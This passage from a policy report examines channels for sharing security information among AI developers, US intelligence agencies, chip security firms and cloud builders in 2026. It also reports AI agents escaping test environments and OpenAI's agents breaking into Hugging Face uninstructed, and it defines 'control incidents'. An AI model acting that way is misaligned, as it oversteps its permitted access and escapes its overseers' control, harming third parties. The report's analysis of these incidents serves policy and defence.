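Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer could learn that its model had crossed the threshold but not which test it had done well on, and might not know what to fix. The order also rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days of access, and that Trump had postponed signing because he feared the order would hold back American companies.

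The White House said it finished the detailed framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. According to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had jointly commented on a draft, and the framework reportedly leaves out open models. That omission is odd because an open model can't be recalled after its release, even though anyone can then test it, so early notice is more useful to the government for open models than for models a company can switch off.

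It is also unclear who takes part. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the participating companies. The same month, five Democratic senators wrote to the administration to ask which agencies would make the decisions and how a developer could appeal. Answers would have helped Anthropic in June, when the withdrawal order covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 even though intelligence agencies had been given early access.

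### Gold Eagle

The same executive order created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models find. It opened in mid-July 2026 and is housed at the Treasury Department, partly because large banks were among the first users of Mythos. The Pentagon and CISA help run it.

A company or researcher submits a flaw through VINCE, an online platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Software removes duplicates and ranks the remaining reports. Analysts at the university's CERT Coordination Center, which has handled such reports for decades, can then contact whoever maintains the faulty program. Engineers from government and industry are meant to help with the fix and get it to the hospitals, banks and utilities that need it. This last stage was unfinished when the clearinghouse launched, and officials were still building a way to share details of the flaws without leaking them, according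 to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

Katie Moussouris, who runs a security consultancy, told Cybersecurity Dive that the centre did not have enough analysts for a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. Attackers already had working exploits an average of seven days before the fix came out, according to figures the security company Mandiant published in March, so a delay of weeks would defeat the purpose. Moussouris also warned that a single store of unfixed flaws would be a valuable target for any foreign intelligence service.

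Some critics think the government should not be doing this at all. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security company Corridor, said the private sector was already doing a great job. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the software company Chainguard have each started their own projects. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard and works in the same market as Stamos, doubted that most people would think of Gold Eagle as the first place to report a flaw, but he saw an important role for the government in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it.

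Gold Eagle's greatest value could come from what the government knows about attackers. If an intelligence agency learns that a foreign service is preparing to use a certain kind of flaw, officials can move fixes for it up the list without explaining why. A water company can then follow the list without a security clearance. It is not public whether Gold Eagle uses intelligence this way.

Gold Eagle's results are hard to judge because the government has published little beyond the claim that reports are coming in. Paul Hastings' *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse* noted in July that nobody outside the program knew which private companies were involved. Gold Eagle handles only software flaws. According to a law firm's note on Mondaq, a company reporting an active attack still has to use other channels, so a developer whose agent had broken into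 a hospital would not report it to Gold Eagle. The program relies on the 2015 information-sharing law, and a White House official told reporters that it would be "fundamentally challenged" if that law lapsed.

### The June memorandum and its 120-day task

The most ambitious plan for sharing is one paragraph in a longer document about AI in the military and intelligence agencies. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" that would help secure the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include:

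- sharing threat intelligence
- joint exercises in attacking AI systems
- help with vetting staff
- research that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support like that which defence contractors receive.

This covers much of what the companies lack. A developer with a suspicious job applicant could ask an agency to check the name. A data centre builder could ask people who know how states attack such sites to review its plans, as Harris and Harris had recommended a year earlier. The paragraph isn't limited to developers, so a neocloud or a firmware company could also volunteer.

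The 120 days ended on 3 October, and no agency appears to have announced a partnership under this paragraph by late November. The agencies did publish two documents that fit the task, the September advisory on distillation (which the memorandum had named as a threat) and the October guidance for developers. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the agencies called the Chinese tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" in the advisory. But publishing documents for anyone to download is not a partnership, and the agencies did not use either document to warn a particular company about a particular threat.

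The work may be happening in secret. Agencies seldom announce whom they brief, and the memorandum called for a classified annex by early September. Companies might also prefer secrecy, since foreign customers could be wary of a developer whose staff the NSA helps to vet. If the work is secret, outsiders cannot yet tell whether any builder has received the advice promised in the paragraph, and a builder that has not received it may not know whom to ask.

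Three other parts of the memorandum affect sharing. Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his AI policy, but agencies may make exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as sharing threat intelligence. A company in a dispute with the Pentagon, as Anthropic was, could therefore lose its contracts and still exchange warnings. Trump also ordered the intelligence agencies to collect more on foreign AI. The State Department must plan how to share the findings with allies, but the provision does not mention American developers. Finally, he asked officials to start building a reserve of AI experts from outside government, which could eventually supply some of the missing people who understand two fields.

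### The White House task force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. According to Notizie.it's *Super Intelligence Force*, nobody in the industry knew about it beforehand. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. His vice-chairs come from the Pentagon, the government's personnel office and the Federal Trade Commission, and the members include a representative of the NSA. The force's initial term of 120 days runs until about the start of February 2027.

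At its first meeting, in October, the task force agreed to develop ways for AI developers to give the government early warning of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Such a system, if it worked, would have passed on several of the facts that did not get through in the summer, including OpenAI's internal compromise in early July. On 12 November Emil Michael, a vice-chair and the Pentagon's technology chief, spoke about progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cyber information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The White House did not say who would receive the reports, how quickly developers would have to send them or whether developers could refuse. Its description of the October plans mentioned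 no new law or rule, which suggests that reporting will be voluntary.

CISA is not part of the task force, although its job is to protect critical infrastructure. Geller (2026) pointed this out the day after the announcement (*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*). A month later, experts told him that without CISA the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators (*As the White House touts its AI task force*). CISA had already been losing staff, and more than a thousand people have left, including specialists in AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. An industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026).

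Companies could also lose legal protection because CISA is not on the task force. A developer that reported a breach directly to Clayton's staff would bypass the Homeland Security channels that the 2015 law favours. The task force could solve this by using those channels. CISA does still work with the NSA on AI outside the task force.

### The October guidance

On 16 October CISA, the NSA and CAISI published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, largely in response to the summer's escapes. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls them the government's most detailed guidance so far on securing test environments. The agencies advise developers to test their controls before relying on them, not to rely solely on other AI systems as monitors, and to involve senior executives in decisions to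 restart a test.

Its definitions may be the most useful part for information sharing, because until developers count the same things, nobody can say which of them has more incidents or whether the total is rising. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a "control incident" happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. The July break-in qualifies, because nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. The definition excludes cases where an agent follows an attacker's hidden instructions, though these may still be ordinary cyber incidents. The agencies also define a near-miss, which might cover some of the earlier alerts at OpenAI.

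The agencies also recommend that developers give outsiders a way to report problems to them. In July, a contact point with staff trained to ask the right questions might have helped Hugging Face and OpenAI realize sooner that their incidents were connected.

This channel carries information only from the agencies to the developers. The agencies cannot tell from it whether a developer has followed the advice, and a developer that finds a practice unworkable has no set way to tell them. The guidance covers reporting but creates no duty to report.

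### The Frontier Model Forum and state laws

Rival developers share information mainly through the Frontier Model Forum. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information about flaws that could defeat a model's safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse or attack models, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. The exchange is voluntary, and the government is not a party to it.

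The Forum has disclosed little about how many reports its members share or how quickly. It may have helped against distillation, since Anthropic relied partly on what industry partners had seen, but Anthropic did not say whether that information came through the Forum. xAI is not a member, although the Chinese companies allegedly copied Grok along with other models. If one of the other three developers sees an attack on all four American models, it can therefore warn the other two through the Forum but has to reach xAI some other way. The government's own plan for an AI information-sharing centre was still under discussion in February 2026, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

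Only state law imposes a reporting duty written specifically for frontier developers. Since January 2026 California has required them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, whereas most other rules and agreements concern models about to be released. The office may pass incident reports on to the federal government.

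California's definition of a critical incident is narrow, though. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign state could copy a frontier model without triggering the duty. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether the July break-in met this standard.

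New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report incidents faster than California does from January 2027, within 72 hours of determining that one has happened. It is too early to say what either law has achieved. The public cannot request California's incident reports, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Both laws apply to developers, so a cloud company that notices someone copying weights from a tenant's machines has no duty under either law to report it.

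### Former intelligence officers

Developers also acquire some of the government's knowledge by hiring its former employees. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report on this hiring. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and OpenAI's board includes Paul Nakasone, who once ran the NSA. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff for risks. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA.

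Such people know how foreign services recruit employees, which office in Washington deals with which problem and what a useful report looks like. They can probably get their calls returned. But their secrecy agreements last for life, so they are not allowed to share classified facts, even with an employer that needs them. Advising the employer to avoid a certain supplier could also be risky if the advice revealed a secret.

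What former intelligence officials know goes out of date, and usually only one employer benefits from it. A small neocloud is unlikely to attract a former CIA deputy director. Nobody at the agency is responsible for sending these officials anything after they leave, so hiring them does not create a regular channel. It does make other channels work better, because an agency that wants to warn a company needs someone there who will understand the warning.

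### A warning about encryption

In December 2026 information seems to have moved well in both directions between AI developers and the government. Leading developers told the government about discoveries that affect the security of some encryption methods now in use. The NSA then advised agencies with national security systems to upgrade their encryption, and to isolate and monitor any systems they could not fix immediately, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. After consulting technology companies, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office also said that there was no immediate and widespread threat.

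The developers had the new mathematics, and the NSA knew which government systems depended on the affected methods. Companies outside AI development also heard about it. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had been "briefed on something" and could not yet give all the details, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

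It was also an easy case. The remedy already existed, because NIST had published standards for stronger encryption and the government had been urging everyone to adopt them for years. No developer had to admit a mistake, and Anthropic had publicly described a related discovery a few days earlier. A developer whose agents have broken into a government website has much more to lose by calling the NSA. The public also does not know which channel the developers used or how long they had known.

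Arab News names eight companies that signed a joint statement supporting the advice: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. None is a neocloud or a specialist in hardware security. Yet the NSA's advice involves replacing hardware as well as software. Companies such as Thales and Utimaco, which make sealed modules for storing keys, would know how long that takes.

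### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute does much the same job as CAISI. Both belong to government departments and depend on developers' consent, and Microsoft has signed similar agreements with each. The British institute has far more money and still publishes its findings. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on tests of more than 30 models, and a neocloud or chip maker could read about general trends there without knowing anyone in government.

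The institute also works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The centre gives public advice to companies and can draw on GCHQ's secrets when deciding what to advise. It also runs Industry 100, a scheme in which companies lend it staff part-time. These people learn what the government needs to know and then go back to their employers, whereas an officer OpenAI hires from the CIA usually leaves government for good.

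The British arrangement also has limits. Most of the developers are American, so Britain cannot compel much from them, and American officials benefit from a British test only if someone passes on the result. The institute mainly studies models and their safeguards, so it would not normally learn that a neocloud's network was badly configured or that a batch of servers had suspect firmware. A larger CAISI modeled on it would therefore improve the link between developers and government but do little for hardware security companies and cloud builders.

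### Which pairs have a regular channel

A regular channel needs someone responsible for sending, someone responsible for receiving, and timely delivery. Three of the six pairs of groups have a regular channel for some of the facts they need to exchange, but none has one for everything.

| | National security agencies | Hardware security companies | Cloud builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Partly. Capability tests before release, but few threat warnings or incident reports | No. Purchase contracts and the voluntary SL5 Task Force | Partly. Rental contracts, and the Frontier Model Forum for Amazon, Google and Microsoft |
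| National security agencies | | No. Reports of single flaws and public advisories | No. Public advisories, and customer records that the Commerce Department can request |
| Hardware security companies | | | Partly. Early warnings of flaws to enrolled clouds, and customer checks passed to chip sellers |

Hardware security companies and neoclouds are the least connected to the government and to developers' test results. No neocloud appears by name in the accounts of CAISI's agreements, the talks on Executive Order 14409, the Frontier Model Forum or the December statement. Some may take part in Gold Eagle, whose members are secret, and the security chief of Fluidstack, a neocloud, helped with the SL5 standard. But developers' test results reach both groups only through publication or private arrangement.

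They are better connected to each other, through Nvidia's early-warning programme and the customer checks under the November rule on remote access. Both work because someone has a reason to maintain them. Nvidia wants its chips to stay trusted, and a seller that skips the checks could break the law.

Access to these channels also varies widely within the groups. Amazon, Google and Microsoft build models as well as data centres, and all three have long sold cloud services to the intelligence agencies, so they employ people with clearances. Nvidia attended the White House meeting on the framework for Executive Order 14409. Smaller companies such as Eclypsium and Lucid Computing have no comparable access, although a firmware company may be the first to see that someone has tampered with a server.

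Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a foreign state has doctored the management controllers in one batch of servers, and that both Microsoft and a neocloud have bought some. The agency could brief a cleared security officer at Microsoft that day, but it might find nobody at the neocloud it could legally tell. It would then have to strip out the source and send an unclassified warning, which takes longer, or publish an advisory and hope that someone there reads it. If OpenAI rented the neocloud's doctored servers, its model would run on them in the meantime.

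## The argument for more sharing and the objections to it

Better channels between the four groups are worth building only if they improve decisions by more than they cost. The case for them has five premises:

1. Important decisions about advanced AI depend on facts that several groups hold separately.
2. No group can obtain the others' facts by itself in time.
3. A channel can deliver those facts in a form the recipient can use.
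4. The people who receive them would then decide better.
5. The gain is greater than the cost, including the harm from leaks and abuse.

All five have to be true of the same piece of information. For example, a chip maker could easily send officials its complete designs, but most officials would learn nothing useful from them. An agency's account of how it recruited a spy might be very useful to a developer, but sending it could get the spy killed. The argument can therefore succeed for some kinds of information and fail for others.

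### Decisions that depend on scattered facts

In 2026 officials and companies made several important decisions without facts that other groups had. In "hidden profile" experiments, psychologists have studied how much this harms decisions. They divide the evidence among a group's members so that the complete set favours one option while each member's share favours another.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. There were 16 facts about each candidate. In some groups everyone read all of them. In others each member read only ten per candidate, which the researchers had selected to make the best candidate, A, look bad:

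| Candidate | The complete facts | What each member read |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 good, 4 neutral, 4 bad | 2 good, 4 neutral, 4 bad |
| B | 4 good, 8 neutral, 4 bad | 4 good, 5 neutral, 1 bad |
| C | 4 good, 8 neutral, 4 bad | 1 good, 8 neutral, 1 bad |

Each member knew a different two of A's eight good points, so together the group knew all eight. The researchers had also warned everyone that the others might know different things.

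Of the 18 groups in which everyone read everything, 83% chose A. Of the 38 groups with divided information, only 18% did. Some of the 38 had a different arrangement, in which half the members leaned towards B and half towards C, but they did no better. Discussion did not correct the error. With the arrangement in the table, the share of students who preferred B rose from 61% before they talked to 75% afterwards. The seven groups with divided information that chose A all had at least two members who preferred A from the start.

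This can happen even when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact he knows. A fact that only one member knows then has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that all four know has a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴). Stasser and Titus add that people tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

Later experiments had similar results. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 of them in 2012 and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which every member had all the information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. Larger groups talked longer but typically spent more of that time on what everyone already knew. Inviting more companies to a meeting may therefore do little good by itself. *When Do Institutions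 Beat Intelligence?* (2026) cites research in which groups coordinated better when members knew who had which expertise.

A fair objection is that the experimenters rigged the evidence. Stasser and Titus give an example with seven arguments for one option and four for another, divided among three people. If the arguments are divided evenly, each person still sees more arguments for the better option, and the group chooses correctly without sharing anything. Many real decisions may be like this. The students also had no reason to mislead each other, whereas AI companies are rivals. Toma, Vasiljevic and colleagues (2012) reviewed the research, taking participants' competitive motives into account, and came to doubt some of the classic results.

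But an adversary can also deliberately divide the evidence so that no one party sees the pattern, as Stasser and Titus did in their experiments. The Chinese companies that allegedly copied American models spread their requests over many accounts and suppliers, so each supplier saw what looked like ordinary customers.

A made-up calculation shows how much pooling can add in such a case. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a hostile campaign is under way. Five companies each have a piece of evidence that is three times as likely to appear if the campaign is real as if it is not. Each piece then triples the odds, which start at 1 to 99:

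odds after k pieces = (1/99) × 3ᵏ

| Pieces of evidence combined | Chance that the campaign is real |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 5 | 71% |

A security chief who puts the chance at 3% will probably get on with other work, but at 71% she would be negligent not to investigate. None of the five companies could raise its estimate from 3% to 71% alone, however good its analysts were.

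The calculation assumes that the five pieces of evidence are independent, which is often false. If all five companies bought the same faulty list of suspicious addresses, they have only one piece of evidence between them, and the chance stays at 3%. If the pieces partly overlap, so that the first triples the odds and each later one raises them by half, the chance is about 13%. Companies that saw nothing suspicious also have evidence. If four of the five saw something suspicious and the fifth found a fact that cuts the odds by two-thirds, the chance is 21%. If the companies shared only alarms, they would miss that fact and put the chance at 45%.

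The first premise is therefore well supported for hidden campaigns and incidents that involve several companies. It is weaker for decisions that officials make mainly on political grounds, such as whether to sell chips to China before a summit.

### Whether a group could find out for itself

A group can often get the knowledge it lacks by hiring, buying or investigating. Developers recruit former intelligence officers, and a government that wanted to understand AI chips could fund a laboratory to take them apart. Nanos and colleagues found serious weaknesses in neoclouds using public descriptions of flaws, their own experience and the latest AI models. Where this works, it is usually better than a channel for sharing information, because nobody has to trust anyone else's account.

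Other facts are out of reach because the law or an owner's secrecy protects them. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) describes what companies and agencies need from each other. Companies need intelligence about what hostile groups are attempting, because without it they are designing safeguards against theoretical dangers. Agencies need quick reports of suspicious users, with unnecessary private details removed, so that they can recognise a pattern. Hersman used to run the Pentagon agency that counters weapons of mass destruction, which gives her relevant experience and perhaps a preference for classified solutions.

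She thinks the gap is most serious in biology. Cyberattacks are common, so a developer can learn from past ones, and companies already have ways to exchange warnings about them. Biological attacks are very rare, and she says government and industry have no established way to share information on them. She cites a benchmark on which 2025 models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, though she acknowledges it measures knowledge and not the ability to make a weapon.

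The strength of the second premise also depends on how much time a group has to decide. Outsiders usually learn what a model can do once it is on sale, and academic researchers eventually published the physical attack on chip protections. An agency planning a data centre policy over a year can wait for such results or commission its own. But the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, so officials could use only what they already had and what they could learn by telephone. The premise is strongest for incidents and new releases. For slower decisions, it holds mainly when the missing fact is an intelligence secret, such as the methods a hostile state would use against a building.

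### The record of automated sharing

Congress has already funded one large sharing program. Under the 2015 law, CISA runs a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing, which passes warnings between computers without anyone having to write a report. A typical warning might contain the internet address of a server that attackers use. In *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security examined how much it was used.

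| Year | Participating organisations | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 104 | No figure given |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The number of participants in CISA's threat-sharing service fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The number of indicators also collapsed, mainly because one federal partner, which had shared about 9 million items, stopped taking part. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* attributes its departure to unspecified security concerns. The number of indicators later recovered, mostly because of one cybersecurity company that joined in March 2024. It supplied 89% of the indicators open to all participants and 83% of those for federal agencies.

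The service costs an average of $1 million a month to run, which came to roughly $114,000 per participant in 2024. An audit the year before had criticised CISA over missing information about the programme's funding, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*.

Even when the volume of shared information was high, its quality was sometimes poor. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* reports that in 2019 and 2020, when participation was still growing, recipients could not always use the information to identify a threat and deal with it. The inspector general surveyed 135 participants for the latest audit, and only ten replied, none of them federal agencies. Those ten found the service useful, but participants who had given up on it had little reason to reply.

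Two months earlier, Congress's auditors had given a more favourable assessment. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that the 2015 law had helped companies and agencies share threat information, and noted that companies had no readily available way to do so before. GAO relied largely on what agencies and their inspectors had reported. Both assessments can be right, because a service can help its users even if it has few of them.

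The automated service's decline suggests that a new channel will not attract and keep participants without active effort. CISA's auditors blamed part of the decline on inadequate outreach to new and existing participants. The service is a less direct test of what AI decisions need, because it was built to move millions of small technical items, such as internet addresses, which an attacker can replace in minutes. A warning that a new model can break into hospital networks, or that one supplier's cooling controllers are suspect, might arrive only a few times a month, and it needs a person at each end who can ask and answer questions.

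Channels of that kind have worked when nobody had to admit a failure, as with the nuclear filter that Anthropic built with government experts and the exchange between developers and the NSA about encryption. A substantial number of people in private companies also have clearances. CISA had 1,991 active ones for them in 2024, though these cover every industry it works with. Hersman argues that the existing bodies still lack the legal powers, classified computer systems and highly cleared staff to analyse AI threats with companies. This evidence suggests that a channel can convey the facts in usable form, but only with more continuous work than the government put into its last one.

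### Whether better-informed people decide better

Sharing information helps only if the people who receive it use it. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three decided which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They talked more about the facts they all knew, but only the amount of discussion about facts that only some of them knew affected how well they decided. Stasser and Titus' fully informed groups also did much better than the others, but still chose the wrong candidate 17% of the time.

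There is also a little evidence from AI security. Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos models for defensive work. Nanos and colleagues found that the number of software flaws its members disclosed rose more from the year before than the number disclosed by similar organisations outside the project. This suggests that members put their early access to use. But members also have a reason to publicise their fixes, and the researchers ran many other tests in which they expected to find a large effect of AI on security but did not. They warned that anyone who looks for enough relationships will eventually find one by chance.

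The most damaging result for the argument comes from *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm* (Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, 2003). Participants read partial information about a hiring decision and then, instead of joining a group discussion, read a written record of one in which every fact came out. When the partial information was misleading, most participants still failed to find the right candidate. A second experiment traced this to participants judging the facts in favour of the candidate they had already chosen. If officials are like these participants, giving them the missing facts after they have formed a view will seldom change it.

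In some cases in 2026, information seems to have reached people without changing the outcome. Anthropic said on the first day that other models could do what Fable 5 had done, but the order stayed in force for 18 days. Trump said the intelligence about Nvidia's chief executive made little impact on him. OpenAI's staff had received two alerts about their agents before the break-in at Hugging Face.

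Disagreement may help groups solve hidden profiles. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues found that groups solved them significantly more often when their members disagreed beforehand, even if none favoured the right answer. These groups discussed the question more intensively and with somewhat less bias. Stasser and Titus had earlier looked for this effect without finding it. Only 12% of their groups with conflicting views chose A, against 24% of those whose members leaned the same way, but with about 20 groups of each kind the difference could easily be due to chance. The newer result is still a reason to deliver facts early, to several people who do not all think alike.

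Some facts leave much less room for interpretation than a candidate's character does. A company that learns its access keys are public will replace them whatever it thought before, as Hugging Face did within days. The fourth premise is therefore fairly safe for warnings with an obvious remedy, but doubtful for facts that feed into a judgement officials have already partly made.

### Shared too little, then too widely

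The best-known case for more sharing comes from the failure to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission found that the CIA had learned in January 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected al-Qaeda operative, held an American visa. In March 2000 the agency learned that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It did not ask for either man to be put on the government's watchlist until late August 2001, and both helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Phoenix warned that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. The next month the authorities detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a suspicious flight student, in Minnesota. Nobody connected these reports, which the Commission blamed on a culture of "need to know", in which officials must decide in advance who will need a fact. It recommended a culture of sharing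 instead.

Hindsight makes this precedent look stronger than it is. It is now clear which four or five reports mattered, but in the summer of 2001 they were among thousands of others, many about plots that came to nothing. If every agency had received every report, analysts would have had even more to read. The Commission acknowledged this problem and did not claim that any single step would have stopped the attacks. But hindsight does little to excuse the watchlist failure, because the CIA needed no special insight to see that border officials should know about a suspected terrorist with a visa.

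The agencies did share more afterwards, and one result was a very large leak. The State Department made its diplomatic cables available on a military network that hundreds of thousands of people could use. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a young army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 of them for WikiLeaks, and the department then cut the network's access to its database. Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old computer technician in the Air National Guard, posted secret documents about the war in Ukraine to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. Edward Snowden's 2013 leak from the NSA is less clearly a result of the increased sharing, because he was a system administrator, and system administrators had broad access before 2001 too.

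A second made-up calculation shows why large audiences are dangerous. Suppose 50 organisations receive a secret, and each has a 2% chance of leaking it in any year. The chance of at least one leak in the year is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

With five recipients it would be about 10%. The real figure would depend heavily on the least careful recipient. Some leaks also do more harm than others. If an unclassified warning to replace a certain part becomes public, the attacker learns that defenders have noticed. If the intercepted message behind the warning leaks, the agency could also lose its access to that attacker.

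The two calculations conflict less than they seem to, because the gain in the first depends on how many organisations send evidence and the danger in the second depends on how many receive it. Five companies can report to one small team, which can then reach the 71% figure without passing the evidence to 50 others. The team's warning can contain much less information than the reports it received. Manning, by contrast, could search and copy an entire database that had little to do with her work.

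A small team still has the weakness the Commission described, because it may not realise that a particular neocloud needs a warning. It also doesn't help the company that bears the burden of reporting while others benefit. But it makes the fifth premise plausible for the facts that most need pooling, provided the other drawbacks are tolerable.

### Surveillance

People ask AI models about their illnesses, debts, marriages and politics. A channel that carried these conversations to intelligence agencies would give the government a powerful new way to watch its own citizens. Companies could volunteer records that an agency isn't allowed to collect itself. The permitted uses of shared data can also widen over time. The 2015 law is about cybersecurity, but it already lets agencies use the data they receive to investigate some fraud and identity theft.

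The official record on privacy is fairly good so far. GAO found that all seven agencies with duties under the law had written privacy guidelines, and the intelligence community's inspector general reported in 2023 that agencies had removed personal information before sharing. This is reassuring for technical warnings, which seldom contain much private information. It is little reassurance for conversations, where the private content is often the evidence. If someone asks a worrying question about a pathogen, for example, removing the question would leave an analyst with nothing useful.

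Sharing customers' nationalities could supply a list of people to cut off, because the June order against Anthropic applied to foreign nationals as a class. Users who fear being reported may also switch to open-weight models on their own computers, where no company can notice misuse.

This is a strong argument against sending customer records to the government in bulk. It hardly applies to test results, chip flaws or site plans, which contain almost no personal information. Distillation campaigns are the hardest case, because finding them requires comparing accounts across companies. Companies could compare patterns of use and payment first, and identify an account only after several of them had found a match. Some innocent customers would still match, and someone outside the companies and agencies would need to be able to check how often that happened.

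### Collusion and capture

Regular meetings among the largest companies could also serve their commercial interests. They might agree on a security standard that only they can afford, or use safety as an excuse to delay products together. They might also keep warnings among themselves, which gives them a greater advantage over outsiders the longer the secrecy lasts. Nanos and colleagues report that AMD made the researcher who found one serious flaw keep it secret for 124 days, when 90 is standard.

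Opening membership to every neocloud and small developer would weaken this objection, but having more recipients would make a leak more likely. A neutral body can reduce this conflict, though not eliminate it, by giving small companies the fix without the full explanation and publishing the rest after a fixed period. The collusion objection concerns what rivals tell each other, and a developer that reports only to the government gains no opportunity to fix prices.

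Reporting to the government has a different danger, regulatory capture, in which an agency gradually comes to serve the companies it oversees. An agency that gets its facts and many of its recruits from developers may adopt their view of which risks matter. A company can also choose what to report, and CAISI is too small to check everything.

But an agency without a channel for sharing information depends on the companies even more. In June, the most useful comparison between Fable 5 and weaker models came from Anthropic, the company with the most to gain from it. Officials who also heard regularly from rival developers, chip makers and cloud builders could have asked one of them instead. The risk of capture is a better argument for using several sources, and for separating the people who receive confidential reports from those who write the rules, than for not sharing information.

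Sharing can also give the government too much influence over the companies. Hersman supports closer cooperation but calls the way the government exercised control in June "seemingly punitive and arbitrary" and says trust is running low. A developer that relies on an agency for warnings about spies may find it hard to refuse that agency's other requests, such as for fewer limits on military use.

### Faster military competition

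Closer ties between AI developers and intelligence agencies could speed up an arms race with China. A chief executive told in a secret briefing that a Chinese rival is weeks behind will probably not slow down to run more safety tests. Hersman notes that the June 2026 memorandum she hopes to build on also calls for the military and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster. Beijing could reasonably conclude that American developers have become part of a military programme, and bring its own developers into one.

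In his 2024 essay Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that leaks to China cause the most reckless kind of race, because they could reduce a lead of one or two years, enough time to make AI safe, to only one or two months. He therefore wants much stricter silos inside the companies, and estimates that only dozens of people at a developer need to know the details of a given breakthrough. But he also thinks private companies lack the expertise to resist state attackers, and wants the NSA to test their defences continually. So although he advocates strong secrecy, he wants agencies and developers to share more with each other, as long as very few people receive it.

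His argument depends on the leading developer using its lead to work on safety. A developer that is a year ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of its American competitors, and it might use the time to stay ahead of them instead. He also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first could gain a decisive military advantage, which nobody can yet show.

The effect of sharing on the race probably depends on what people share. Reports of software flaws, escaped agents and weak chip protections give nobody a new reason to hurry. Secret estimates of a rival's progress give people a reason to hurry if they are alarming, although accurate ones can also calm people down. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet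 Union had only a handful and that the United States was ahead, but the United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

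## Proposals for a standing channel

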